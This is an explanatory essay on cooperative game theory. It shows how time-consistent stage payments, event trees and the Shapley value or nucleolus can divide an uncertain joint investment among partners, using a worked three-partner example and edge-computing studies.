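The problem is most serious for short investments with a large upfront cost. If the asset ran for ten periods and the partners again divided the first period's income in the ratio of their expected shares, O would gain 9.84 by recalculating afterwards, which is 3 per cent of its expected share. The gain is 29 per cent when the asset runs for two periods.

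### Stage payments

A and B can see this coming. If they expect only 20 and 15 from the second period, they need 10 and 5 from the first to reach their agreed shares of 30 and 20. O expects 35 from the second period, so it should pay 5 in the first. These amounts are stage payments, the parts of the partners' total shares that they receive in a particular period. Each equals the initial share minus the expected continuation share:

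$$(30,30,20)-(35,20,15)=(-5,10,5)$$

The shares add up to the 10 that the partners expect to have. Anyone who recalculates them in the second period will get the same amounts the plan already provides.

Game theorists call such a plan time consistent, but they use the term in more than one sense. Petrosyan and Zaccour (2018), in *Cooperative differential games with transferable payoffs*, call an agreement time consistent if, at every later date, every player does at least as well by cooperating as by acting alone. The original plan meets this condition because each partner alone would get nothing. The stage payments also meet a stricter condition, that what a partner has yet to receive always equals that partner's Shapley value for the remaining investment.

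By additivity, the stage payments are the Shapley value of a game in which each coalition's value is the fall in what it can still earn. Between the start and the second period, that amount rises from 20 to 40 for OA and from 0 to 30 for OB, and falls from 80 to 70 for OAB, so the falls are −20, −30 and 10. In equal shares, O and A split the −20, O and B split the −30, and all three split the remaining 60. O, A and B therefore receive −5, 10 and 5, as before.

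The expected stage payments are −5, 10 and 5 in the first period and 35, 20 and 15 in every later period, however long the asset lasts.

### Payments at each node of an event tree

The partners expect to have 10 after the first period, but they have 30 if A earned 60 and are 10 short if it earned 20. Fixed payments of −5, 10 and 5, which total 10, would therefore never match the money available. A similar difficulty arises in the games in *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, where side payments that depend on the next position balance only on average when chance affects that position.

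The partners can solve this with an event tree, a diagram of how uncertainty resolves period by period, with a node for each history so far. Let φᵢ(n) be player i's Shapley value in the game that remains at node n, including any money that arrives or falls due there. The stage payment at n is

$$\beta_i(n)=\varphi_i(n)-\delta\sum_{n'}\pi(n'\mid n)\,\varphi_i(n')$$

where n′ runs over the nodes that can come next, π(n′ | n) is the probability of reaching n′ from n, and δ is the present value of one unit of money received a period later. At a final node, the player receives all of φᵢ(n).

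Parilina and Zaccour (2021), in *Payment schemes for sustaining cooperation in dynamic games*, describe the general procedure in three steps, which on an event tree become:

1. Starting from the final nodes and working backward, find what every coalition could earn from each node onward.
2. Calculate the Shapley value of the remaining game at each node.
3. Subtract the discounted mean of the Shapley values at the next nodes.

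*Strategic support of node-consistent cooperative outcomes in dynamic games* (Parilina and Zaccour, 2016) sets out three conditions that the payments must satisfy on an event tree. Each player's expected discounted payments must add up to that player's share in the whole game. The payments at each node must add up to what the players jointly earn there. Finally, at every node, the payments a player can still expect must equal that player's share in the solution of the remaining game, which here is the Shapley value.

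The formula meets the first condition because each continuation share it subtracts at one node is added back at the next. It meets the second because the Shapley value is efficient, so the payments at n add up to what all the players together can earn from n onward, minus the discounted mean of what they can earn from the next nodes onward. That difference is what they earn at n. This works only if all the players discount the future at the same rate.

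For the investment, with no discounting, the payments are:

| Node | O | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the asset | −40 | −10 | −10 | −60 |
| Either period, if A earns 60 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 90 |
| Either period, if A earns 20 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 50 |

Over the building and the first period together, O, A and B receive 5, 20 and 5 if A earned 60, and −15, 0 and 5 if A earned 20. Their average payoffs are −5, 10 and 5, as before.

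Under the contract, O pays 40 of the building cost and each firm pays 10. Each firm then gives O half of its revenue. The earlier calculation of separate cost shares gave the same amounts, but only if O and B would have built as a pair. The stage payments do not require that assumption, because O and B would certainly use an asset that already existed.

Over both periods, O and A receive 50, 30 or 10 each and B receives 20, which matches the state-by-state Shapley value. The two methods would differ if B's revenue were also uncertain and O and B would not have built as a pair. The state-by-state value would then split an unexpected change in B's revenue among all three partners, because B could have earned nothing without A. The stage payments would split it between O and B, who no longer need A once the asset exists.

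O and A do not need to agree on A's chances, because the payments at every node stay the same as long as both think they would have built without B. In other games, the payments can depend on the probabilities. Parilina and Zaccour (2022), in *Sustainable cooperation in dynamic games on event trees with players' asymmetric beliefs*, compare three ways of combining the players' beliefs into one set of probabilities and find that the choice matters a great deal.

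### From pollution costs to event trees

Leon Petrosyan, whose name also appears as Petrosjan, introduced time consistency into cooperative game theory in 1977. Two years later, Petrosyan and N. A. Danilov proposed spreading each player's share over time through a payment schedule. They studied differential games, in which the players' actions continuously change some quantity, such as a stock of fish or pollution. If yᵢ(t) is player i's share of what remains at time t, the player receives money at the rate

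$$\beta_i(t)=-\frac{dy_i}{dt}$$

so the payments exactly match the fall in the player's remaining share. With discounting at rate r, the payment rate becomes r·yᵢ(t) − dyᵢ/dt, a formula that Wu, Tur and Ye (2025), in *Sustainable cooperation on the hybrid pollution-control game with heterogeneous players*, credit to Petrosyan and Georges Zaccour.

In *Time-Consistent Shapley Value Allocation of Pollution Cost Reduction*, Petrosjan and Zaccour (2003) applied the method to countries that cut pollution together. They calculated every coalition's cost, used the Shapley value to divide the total cost, and then spread each country's share over time so that no country would want to stop cooperating. Timing matters because pollution accumulates, so all the countries benefit for years from emission cuts that one country pays for now.

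These models did not include uncertainty about the future. Event trees came from research in the late 1980s on competition among the few exporters of natural gas to Europe, where future demand was uncertain. *Time-Consistent Shapley Value for Games Played over Event Trees* (Reddy, Shevkoplyas and Zaccour, 2013) combined the two lines of research by spreading the Shapley value over the nodes of a tree.

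### Uncertain end dates

An asset can break down, or a landlord can refuse to renew a lease. Suppose the asset has a 3/4 chance of surviving into the second period, and the partners learn at the end of the first whether it has. O and A would expect only 10 as a pair, O and B would not build, and all three together would expect 62.50. The expected shares fall to 22.50 each for O and A and 17.50 for B.

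Yeung and Petrosyan, in *Subgame Consistent Solution for Random-Horizon Cooperative Dynamic Games*, handle this by multiplying the continuation share by the probability of continuing. They also subtract any final payment, such as scrap value, multiplied by the probability of ending. With no scrap value, the expected first-period payments are

$$(22.5,\,22.5,\,17.5)-\tfrac34(35,\,20,\,15)=(-3.75,\,7.5,\,6.25)$$

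The partners make these payments whether or not the asset survives. If it fails, O is left with a loss of 3.75 while A keeps 7.50, even though A could not have earned anything without O's site.

Parilina and Zaccour (2017), in *Node-consistent Shapley value for games played over event trees*, instead use two payments for each player at each node, one if the game ends there and one if it continues. In the investment, these could be 0, 0 and 10 if the asset fails, and −5, 10 and 5 if it survives. Both sets add up to 10, and their weighted averages equal the single payments above. The first set is the Shapley value when the asset lasts only one period. O and A would have lost 20 together, and B's revenue of 30 turns that into a gain of 10. Two payments seem better for a business partnership, because the asset's failure then affects O and A equally.

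### When today's decisions change later coalition values

So far, nothing the partners do in the first period affects what a coalition can earn in the second. Now suppose A can spend 6 in the first period on a campaign that raises its second-period revenue by 10. O and A would run the campaign even without B, so the expected shares become 32, 32 and 20. Once A has paid for the campaign, the Shapley value of the second period is 40, 25 and 15, because O gets half of A's extra revenue. The stage payments for the first period are therefore −8, 7 and 5, which add up to the 4 left after the campaign.

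O and A each receive 3 less in the first period than they would without the campaign, so O in effect pays half of the campaign's cost. If A had to pay the full 6, it would not run the campaign, because it keeps only half of the extra revenue.

The partners must now recalculate the coalition values after every decision that affects the future. In Parilina and Zaccour's 2016 model, each coalition's value therefore depends on both the node and the current state of the business, such as the stock of pollution or the number of customers. The partners receive stage payments only while everyone keeps to the agreement. If A took its payment and then skipped the campaign, the payment schedule would no longer apply.

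It is less clear what a smaller coalition should be able to earn later on. If three partners build a bigger asset than O and A would have built alone, O and A inherit the bigger one. The partners also have to decide whether those outside a coalition would fight it, look after their own interests, or carry on as before. *Shapley value for differential network games* (2021) takes the last approach, measuring each coalition's worth while everyone continues to cooperate. Parilina and Zaccour warn in their 2021 paper that partners can end up negotiating over which definition to use. The calculation also grows quickly. Their example of five players and ten stages needs 310 coalition values without uncertainty, and 31,713 if each node leads to two others.

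Event trees also assume that the players cannot change the probabilities, as Parilina and Zaccour (2025) point out in *Robust dynamic games played over event trees*. This assumption holds for a campaign that brings in 10 more in every state, but not for one that makes a good period more likely.

In some games, how the players divide the money in one period changes the game they play in the next. *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games* (2012) gives an example in which three players divide 1 in each period. If one player gets everything today, that player can secure nothing tomorrow, while the other two can secure 1/2 each, so the only stable division tomorrow gives those two 1/2 each. But whenever nobody gets more than 4/5, any two players can take everything in the next period, so no division is stable. The stable division tomorrow therefore leaves the players without one the day after.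 The same kind of problem could arise in the investment if a firm used its payment to buy a site of its own.

### Negative payments and credit

A common objection to stage payments is that some are negative. Petrosyan (2015), in *Time-consistency*, notes that the payments are never negative if a player's remaining share never rises. O's remaining share rises from 30 to 35 after the first period, so O has to pay. A large upfront cost always makes some payments negative, because somebody has to pay that cost.

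In one of Petrosyan's examples, the players must make payments long before they earn anything. Four players move in turn, and each can either take 5 and end the game or let it continue. If nobody ends it, each receives 3. Without side payments, the fourth player would take the 5. The third would expect this and take the 5 first, and so on back to the first player.

Stage payments make it worthwhile for everyone to continue. On the third player's turn, the other three pay that player a total of 6.08, including 5.25 from the fourth player. On the fourth player's turn, the others pay that player 4.75, and each player then receives 3 at the end. The fourth player gains 2.50 over these last three stages, but has to pay the 5.25 first.

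O's position is easier because its future income covers the debt. O needs 40 at the start and will receive at least 25 in each period, so a lender who charged no interest would always get the 40 back.

If no bank will lend to O, the firms could pay the whole 60 and keep O's part of the revenue until O had repaid them. After a bad first period O would still owe 15, so it could expect only 20 from the second period instead of 35. O might then want to recalculate and ignore the debt, which is the problem stage payments were meant to solve. Still, a debt of 15 is much easier to prove in court than the value of a coalition that never formed.

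### Why a partner might still break the agreement

Even when an agreement is time consistent, a player might gain by breaking it for one period before the others can react. Parilina and Zaccour's 2016 paper measures this incentive in a simulation of three countries that share a stock of pollution over six dates. Nature absorbs either 45 or 80 per cent of the stock each period. If a country emits more than it agreed to, every country acts in its own interest from the next period on.

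Stage payments reduce the most a country could gain by breaking the agreement from 108.9 to 67.6, or about 3 per cent of the countries' total costs. No country can gain before the third date, whereas without the payments one could gain at the first. However, the payments give the third country more reason to leave, raising its largest gain from 17.8 to 67.6. That country benefits most from the others' restraint, and the payments probably make it give up part of that benefit.

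The temptation to cheat is hard to remove near the end, when players have little future cooperation left to lose. Parilina and Zaccour (2021) propose saving some of the early income for later payments. In their example, two players each earn 10 per round if both cooperate and 4 if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 15. If they play four rounds and keep their 10 each time, both will want to cheat in the last round. They can instead pay themselves 10, 10, 5.50 and 15, with the money saved in the third round earning interest until the fourth. The final payment then equals what a player would get by cheating.

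This works if the players care enough about the future and the gain from cooperation is large enough. If cooperating paid 12 and mutual cheating paid 11, no such schedule would exist for four rounds or fewer. These schedules do not use coalition values, so they do not by themselves give the players their Shapley shares. They also require someone trustworthy to hold the savings.

### Newcomers who gain by waiting

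The picture of players entering a room one by one also has a timing problem. In *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, Lim (2026) treats it as a real payment procedure. A randomly chosen player can either enter and receive their marginal contribution or let another player go first. Everyone must eventually enter, and waiting costs nothing.

Suppose A is randomly chosen to enter the investment first. It would add nothing on its own, so it would receive nothing. If A lets someone else go first and then accepts its next turn, it receives 50 on average if O has entered and 40 if B has, or 45 overall. If A always gave way, it would be sure to enter last and receive 80.

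Lim proves that in every convex game, somebody has a reason to wait unless the game is additive, meaning that the amount each player adds doesn't depend on which coalition they join. Convexity puts the Shapley value in the core, which makes the final division stable, but it also makes this way of paying it unstable. If contributions never grow, nobody gains by waiting.

Lim fixes this by giving each player an account in every coalition. The accounts of a coalition's members add up to its value, and the accounts in the grand coalition equal the shares the players want. Whenever someone enters, each player receives the change in their account. In the investment, O and A could each have 10 in the coalition OA, and every account in a smaller coalition or in OB could be 0. If A enters after O, it receives 10, then another 20 when B arrives. If A enters last, it receives 30 at once. A receives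 30 in total in every order, so it has no reason to wait.

Lim's method resembles the method of stage payments in that each payment is the change in a player's account, so the player's total does not depend on the path. Lim's accounts change as a coalition grows, while the accounts for stage payments change as less of the investment remains.

Many sets of accounts would remove the reason to wait, and so would some payments that do not come from accounts. Lim therefore looks for the payments that do this while staying closest to the original marginal contributions, measured by the sum of squared differences. Suppose three identical players add 0, 60 and 80 in order of entry. Lim's solution gives them 46.67, 50.67 and 42.67 in total. A player offered first place gains nothing by waiting, because 46.67 is the average of the other two payments. The three places still differ in value because the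 adjustment changes the original payments no more than necessary.

The repair can deliver any efficient division, but only if payments can be negative and differ freely between players. Lim also studies a stricter rule, under which the players already in the room split equally any part of a newcomer's contribution that the newcomer does not receive. In the glove market with one left-hand and two right-hand gloves, this lowers the left-hand owner's share from $0.667 to $0.583. If no payment can be negative, it falls further to $0.522. In another game, where only two of the three players contribute anything, the third still gets 1/12 of the total. Limits on who can pay whom, and when, can therefore change the final shares as well as their timing.

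In a real investment, waiting usually means losing revenue. If B stayed out of the first period, the Shapley value of the remaining game would give it 15 in the second. By joining at the start it gets 20, and the extra 5 is its first-stage payment. If the partners instead divided the building cost equally, at 20 each, and then gave O half of each firm's revenue, B would expect only 10 from joining at the start. It would then do better to wait until O and A had built the asset without it.

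## Whether partners stay in and profit when revenues are uncertain

Under an allocation in the core, no group of partners could do better on its own, provided everyone knows what each group could earn. When revenues are random, three partners can all be satisfied with a contract when they sign it, but two of them can later wish they had built without the third.

### Before and after the state is known

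Ieong and Shoham (2008), in *Bayesian Coalitional Games*, describe an agreement as a contract that names each player's payment in every state. A coalition blocks the contract if it could sign one of its own that all its members prefer. The contracts that nobody would block before the state is known form the ex-ante core. If players care only about averages, a contract c belongs to it when every coalition S satisfies

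$$\sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{E}[c_i(\omega)]\ge\mathbb{E}[v_\omega(S)]$$

The ex-post core is stricter, because S must receive at least its own payoff in every state. Averaging those conditions over the states gives the condition above, so every contract in the ex-post core is also in the ex-ante core.

If the partners care only about average payoffs, all the payout rules compared earlier for O, A and B are in the ex-ante core. Whether a rule is in the ex-post core depends on A's total revenue X, which is 120, 80 or 40. The table gives the values of X for which no partner or pair would have done better on its own, assuming that O and A would have built as a pair and earned X − 60.

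| Payout rule | Stable when X is |
|---|---|
| State-by-state Shapley value | at least 20 |
| Fixed fractions of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4 | at most 240 |
| A pays O 30 and B 20, and keeps the rest | at least 50 |
| Equal division of the surprise, with O and A each paying B 0.67 | between 16 and 196 |

Only the third rule fails in the investment as described, because A loses 10 when X is 40 and would have had 0 by staying out.

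If the state-by-state Shapley shares are in the core in every state, the expected shares are in the core of the expected game, but the reverse need not be true. Suppose A earns 80 or 0 per period instead of 60 or 20. The expected game and the expected shares of 30, 30 and 20 stay the same. But if both periods are bad, the partners have nothing to divide, and under the state-by-state value, O and A each pay 10 so that B can receive 20.

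Grabisch and Lorenzini object to the name "ex-post core" because "ex post" usually means that the state is known. Players who know the state would consider only the core of the game that occurred. By that standard, the contract under which A keeps the rest is stable if X turns out to be 80, even though it would have failed at 40.

### What players learn along the way

Players may also know different things before the state is fully revealed. In Ieong and Shoham's main example, one agent cares only about the average payoff and the other dislikes risk. Their contract gives the risk-averse agent 3 in every state and the other agent the rest. Before the state is known, both prefer this to working alone. No contract between them can be in the ex-post core, because in one state they would earn a total of 7 apart and only 6 together.

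Now someone proposes a change. The first agent cannot tell state 1 from state 2, or state 3 from state 4, and the second cannot tell state 2 from state 3.

| State | Probability | Original payments | Proposed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3, 3 | 6, 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 9, 3 | 7.5, 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 3, 3 | 2.8, 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |

In state 4, both agents seem to gain. The second agent knows the state and would get 3.2 instead of 3. The first knows only that the state is 3 or 4, and its average payoff would rise from 2.2 to 2.3.

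But the first agent should consider when the second would accept. The second agent would refuse in state 1. So if the first agent knows that the state is 1 or 2, the second's acceptance means that it is state 2, where the first would lose 1.5. The first agent should therefore refuse. The second agent, knowing that the state is 2 or 3, can then take the first's acceptance to mean state 3, and should also refuse. Of the first four states, the second agent would now accept only in state 4, where the first agent would lose 0.2. The change fails, and the original contract is stable at this stage.

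O would need the same caution if A offered a fixed sum for O's uncertain half of next period's revenue, because A might already have seen its order book.

### Agreements that no court will enforce

Under these definitions, players can commit before they know the state. Habis and Herings (2011), in *Transferable Utility Games with Uncertainty*, assume instead that players can discuss an agreement in advance but cannot commit to it until they know the state.

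In one example, two players face two equally likely states. The first player can earn 1 alone only in the first state, and the second player can do so only in the second. Together they earn 1 in either state. Both dislike risk, so they would like to agree in advance to split the 1 equally. But once the state is known, the player who can earn 1 alone will break the agreement and keep it all. The only agreement that neither player would break gives the whole 1 to that player, which is also the Shapley value calculated separately for each state. Each player's expected share is 1/2, but the players have no way to turn these shares into a steady income.

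Habis and Herings use the term "weak sequential core" for the set of agreements that meet two conditions. First, the payments must be in the core in every state. Second, no coalition may have an alternative that all its members prefer before the state is known and that would itself be in the core of the game among those members in every state. Such agreements exist whenever the game in each state is convex.

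For O, A and B, the state-by-state value meets the first condition. It also meets the second if the partners care only about averages. If they dislike risk, it fails the second, because they would all prefer to divide the surprise equally, with O and A each paying B 0.67. That contract is in the core in every state that can occur. B has no reason to back out even when X is 40, because it still receives 8 and would have nothing alone. So partners who dislike risk can sometimes insure each other without a court to enforce the contract, as long as the insurance never costs anyone more than they gain from staying.

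In *Stochastic bankruptcy games*, Habis and Herings apply the same test to creditors of a bankrupt firm whose assets and debts are both uncertain. Only one of the well-known division rules they try passes. It gives every creditor the same amount, capped at what that creditor is owed.

Coalitions may also leave halfway through an investment. *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games* distinguishes whether a coalition receives what it is due over the whole period from whether it would gain by leaving at some date and carrying on alone. The gain from leaving depends on what the coalition takes with it. In the paper's example, firms in a consortium share know-how, so a group that splits off becomes less productive. Without B, O and A could expect 40 from the second period of the investment, but the stage payments give them 55, so they stay.

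### One set of fractions for every state

A contract that names a payment for every state can be long. Doan and Nguyen (2014) consider the simplest alternative, in which each player gets a fixed fraction of whatever the grand coalition earns. The robust core consists of the fractions y that add up to 1 and satisfy

$$v_\omega(N)\sum_{i\in S}y_i\ge v_\omega(S)$$

for every coalition S and every state ω.

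In the investment, O and A together receive all of X except B's fraction, and without B they would have X − 60. They are satisfied if B's fraction is at most 60/X. This limit is lowest when X is 120, where it is 1/2, so the fractions 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4 easily meet the condition. They would fail to meet it if X could exceed 240. At 280, for example, O and A would receive 210 but could have had 220 without B. Fixed fractions give B a share of A's success, and if that success is large enough, O and A would have more without B.

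The robust core and the ex-post core are both empty if the grand coalition could lose money in even one state while each player alone would have 0. At least one player would have to bear a loss in that state and would have done better to stay out. Almost every real investment can lose money, so definitions this strict rule out nearly all of them.

### Joint investment in edge computing with uncertain demand

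Sakr and colleagues therefore ask how likely it is that the partners are stable, instead of requiring stability in every state. The players are again a network owner and several service providers, and a coalition without the owner gets 0. The coalition chooses its capacity C for the whole investment and a timetable that gives provider i the amount h in hour t. If u is the provider's revenue in that hour, the coalition's payoff is

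$$v_\omega(S)=\sum_t\sum_{i\in S}u^t_{i,\omega}(h_i^t)-\mathrm{Cost}(C)$$

Coalitions choose C and the timetable to maximise their average payoff.

Providers in this model share processors hour by hour, whereas each had its own in the earlier model with known demand. For example, one provider might serve homes, where traffic peaks in the evening, and another might serve offices, where it peaks in the afternoon, so the same processors can bring in revenue during both peaks.

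The expected game always has a non-empty core, so at least one stable division of the payoff exists. The proof gives the entire payoff to the owner, though nobody would propose this division in practice. Coalitions without the owner would earn nothing on their own, so they can't gain by leaving. Coalitions with the owner already receive the entire payoff, and they can't earn more on average by leaving, because the grand coalition could always copy their plan and leave the extra providers idle.

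### The bound on stability

For the random game, Sakr and colleagues call the grand coalition stable with probability at least ν if there is a set of states with that total probability in which the coalition makes a profit and a single list of fractions satisfies everybody. To find ν, they begin with a core division x of the expected game and calculate the smallest margin by which any coalition prefers it to leaving:

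$$\sigma=\min_{S}\left(\sum_{i\in S}x_i-v(S)\right)$$

Following Doan and Nguyen, they turn this margin into a limit on how far each provider's total revenue may depart from its mean:

$$\delta=\min\left(\frac{v(N)}{n},\;\frac{\sigma}{\max_{S}\left[|S|+(n-2|S|)\,\frac{v(S)+\sigma}{v(N)}\right]}\right)$$

Here v is the expected game, n is the number of players, and S runs over all coalitions smaller than N. If every provider stays within δ, the grand coalition is stable.

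The last step is to bound the probability of staying within δ. If a provider's hourly revenues may be correlated, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of a larger deviation to the variance of total revenue divided by δ². Assuming that providers' revenues are independent of one another, the bound is

$$\nu=\prod_i\left(1-\min\left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}_i}{\delta^2},\,1\right)\right)$$

If each provider's revenues are also independent from hour to hour and have known upper and lower limits, Sakr and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. This replaces the ratio with 2 exp(−2δ²/Σr²), where r is the range of revenue in each hour.

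### The bound on profit

Profit is easier to guarantee. If U is the coalition's total revenue and c its cost, the probability that revenue exceeds cost is at least

$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[U]-c)^2}{(\mathbb{E}[U]-c)^2+\mathrm{Var}[U]}$$

This bound makes no assumption about how revenues are correlated. Sakr and colleagues present it as a bound on the probability that every player profits, but that holds only if the sharing rule never gives anyone a loss when the total is positive. Fixed fractions meet this condition, and so does the nucleolus if it must give each player at least what they would have alone. The state-by-state Shapley value can fail it. For example, if A's total revenue were only 10, O and A would lose 5 each while B received 20.

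The two bounds behave differently when applied to O, A and B. The calculation uses the core division with the largest margin and Chebyshev's inequality throughout.

| | Allowed deviation δ | Standard deviation of A's revenue | Bound on stability | Bound on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 independent periods | 16 | 28 | 0 | 89% |
| 10 independent periods | 85 | 63 | 45% | 99% |
| 10 perfectly correlated periods | 85 | 200 | 0 | 91% |

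In all three cases, the partners are certain to make a profit, and fractions equal to their expected shares would satisfy every coalition in every state. A stability bound of 0 therefore does not show whether the partners would split up. The stability bound is low because it depends on the smallest margin of any coalition, while the profit bound depends on the whole expected profit. Correlation between periods widens this gap. The stability bound improves with a longer investment when periods are independent, because the standard deviation grows more slowly than δ, but not when they are perfectly correlated, because both then grow at the same rate.

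### Simulations with independent demand

Sakr and colleagues simulated a five-year investment. Installing one virtual processor costs $10.94 and maintaining it costs $0.0225 an hour, for a total of about $996 over the five years. Each request earns $0.000006, and providers receive around 2,000 requests a second on average. Providers 1, 2 and 3 have similar traffic, provider 4 has much more, and provider 5 has little.

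In the first version, demand in each hour varies independently by up to a fraction σ of its expected level (this σ is unrelated to the margin above). Without provider 5, the bound on stability is 1 at every level of uncertainty. Adding provider 5 to the three similar providers brings it to 0 when demand varies by more than about half. With all five, the results are:

| | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
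|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Provider 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Provider 3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Provider 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Provider 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Whole coalition | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model doesn't include attitudes to risk, and these figures are only lower bounds, so two conclusions that Sakr and colleagues draw don't follow: that the largest provider is reluctant to join because it dislikes risk, and that mixing large and small providers makes a coalition unstable. Provider 5 adds little to the coalition, so the coalition of all the other providers has only a small margin, which makes δ small. Provider 4 has the most revenue, so its revenue fluctuates most in dollars, and those fluctuations are the most likely to exceed δ.

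The owner-takes-all division gives a better idea of the true probability. It satisfies the robust core in every state where the grand coalition makes a profit and no smaller coalition would have earned more. Hourly fluctuations almost cancel out over five years, so both conditions probably hold on nearly every path, with or without provider 5.

The bound on profit is 1 even when σ is 1, and all six players made money on all 100 simulated paths. This is unsurprising at these prices, since a provider with steady average traffic would earn roughly $1.9 million over five years from processors costing about $130,000.

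### Simulations with persistent demand

In the second version, high or low demand tends to last, and a number α between 0 and 1 sets how much of demand is random. Chebyshev's inequality gives no useful bound on stability here, but the bound on profit still works. For an owner and two providers over five years, the results are:

| | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on profit | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
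| Coalition profits | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Owner profits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Provider 1 profits | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Provider 2 profits | 1 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

The bound is close to the simulated frequency throughout. "Likely" is too strong for the last column, where the odds are not much better than even. A bound of 0.50 means the standard deviation of total revenue is as large as the expected profit.

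The owner never lost money. Sakr and colleagues attribute this to its veto, which gives it a strong claim on a gain. The veto can't be the whole explanation, because the nucleolus would split a loss equally between an owner and a single provider.

The losses also depend on how the coalition pays. About 99 per cent of a processor's cost is maintenance, and the model assumes the partners buy all of it in advance. If they could pay by the hour, they could switch machines off when demand fell short, and would probably lose much less.

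Sakr and colleagues also varied the Hurst parameter H, which measures how strongly demand persists. Profit became more likely as H rose from 0.3 to 0.7. They suggest that persistence protects the investment from short-term fluctuations, but raising H also raises average demand in their model, which could explain the result by itself. Average demand after t hours is proportional to t to the power H, so by the end of five years it is about 70 times as high with H = 0.7 as with H = 0.3. A fair test of persistence would hold average demand fixed.

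### Why the providers use the nucleolus

Sakr and colleagues calculate the nucleolus once the investment is over and revenues are known. Each player then gets back what it paid towards the cost, plus its share of the payoff, which may be negative. Sakr and colleagues chose the nucleolus because it is based on the dissatisfaction of every coalition and lies in the core whenever the core is not empty.

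The Shapley value had that guarantee in the earlier model because the game was convex. Sharing processors hour by hour can destroy convexity. Suppose a unit of capacity costs 10. A daytime provider would earn 12 from one unit, and two night-time providers would earn 6 each. The owner and the daytime provider together make a profit of 2. Adding one night-time provider raises the profit to 8, because the unit is otherwise idle at night. Adding the second doesn't raise it further, because a second unit would cost more than it earned.

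| | Owner | Daytime provider | Each night-time provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| Nucleolus | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The Shapley value gives the owner, the daytime provider and one of the two night-time providers a combined 7.50, but these three could earn 8 without the other night-time provider. The nucleolus removes this incentive to break away by giving the night-time providers nothing, even though the machine would stand idle at night without them.

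### Limited capacity and changing membership

In the models discussed so far, every member stays in the coalition once it forms. *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (Patanè, 2026) fixes capacity at the start and lets providers join or leave each day. A provider that takes part must receive a reserved minimum of capacity, even on days when another provider could use it more profitably.

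Reservations can make a provider's contribution negative. Suppose an operator has 10 units. One provider can earn 1 from each unit, and another earns 3 in total but must have 6 units reserved. The operator and the first provider earn 10 without the second provider, but all three together earn only 7. The Shapley value gives the operator 4.50, the first provider 3 and the second −0.50. No division of the 7 is stable, since the operator and the first provider could earn 10 on their own. The second provider's negative share is a sign that it should stay out.

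Patanè proves that when the operator is present, each provider adds less as more providers join, which is the opposite of convexity. Under the proposed rule, a provider suspends its service when its contribution falls far enough below the average per active provider. It returns when it would add a large enough fraction of the coalition's total. That fraction is higher when the provider's demand is volatile and when more of the investment remains.

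The simulations cover five services over three years. Their reservations take up 63 per cent of capacity, and autonomous driving alone accounts for nearly half. In the main run, the coalition earned 12.4 per cent more by changing its membership than it would have by keeping all five services in, and 94.6 per cent of what a planner with full information could have earned. Autonomous driving took part on only a fifth of the days and received Shapley payments totalling 16,426. If all five services had always stayed in, it would have had to pay 45,844. Over 30 runs, the median gain from changing membership was 13.3 per cent.

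The gain depends on capacity and on the order in which providers leave and join. The rule handles departures before arrivals, and reversing that order turned the median gain into a 31 per cent loss. With 20 per cent less capacity, the median gain rose to 35.3 per cent. With twice the capacity, the rule did 3.7 per cent worse than fixed membership because it still excluded services that would have added something. On 998 of the 1,095 days, whichever providers were members, at least one provider wanted to join or leave.

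Providers rely on the operator to tell them how much they add, and the operator could lie. Patanè proposes random audits with a penalty large enough to remove the gain from lying. If audits took place on 15 per cent of days and always caught a lie, the penalty would have to average about 650, or two fifths of the coalition's average daily value. The simulations take the original investment as given, so they do not show whether the providers would have paid for capacity they might later be unable to use.

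### Contribution or stability

In the two-period investment, the Shapley value and the nucleolus are both in the core in every state, so stability gives no reason to prefer either. The table lists the payments to O, A and B.

| A's total revenue | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50, 50, 20 | 45, 45, 30 |
| 80 | 30, 30, 20 | 26.67, 26.67, 26.67 |
| 40 | 10, 10, 20 | 13.33, 13.33, 13.33 |

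The nucleolus takes little account of what the partners contribute. In the expected game, it would give each of them a third of the 80 whether O and A could earn nothing without B or as much as 26.67. It also gives A less reason to work when business is poor, because A keeps only a third of any extra revenue when X is below 90, compared with half under the Shapley value. The partners could also quarrel over whether to apply the nucleolus before or after the state is known, a choice that makes no difference to average Shapley shares.

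The case for the nucleolus is strongest when partners can leave and have close substitutes, like the night-time providers. A rule that rewards them for what they might have added is of little use if the others exclude one of them. The case is weaker when everybody signs for the full term, as in the model of Sakr and colleagues, because nobody can leave after a bad year, even a coalition that would have done better on its own. Before signing, partners should check that the expected shares are in the core and find out how likely they are to lose money.

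O, A and B should therefore use the Shapley value. If they fear that A's revenue could fall below 20, they can agree to treat O and A as not having built in that case. The Shapley value then divides whatever is left equally, as the nucleolus would, and nobody pays for another partner's profit while the total is positive.
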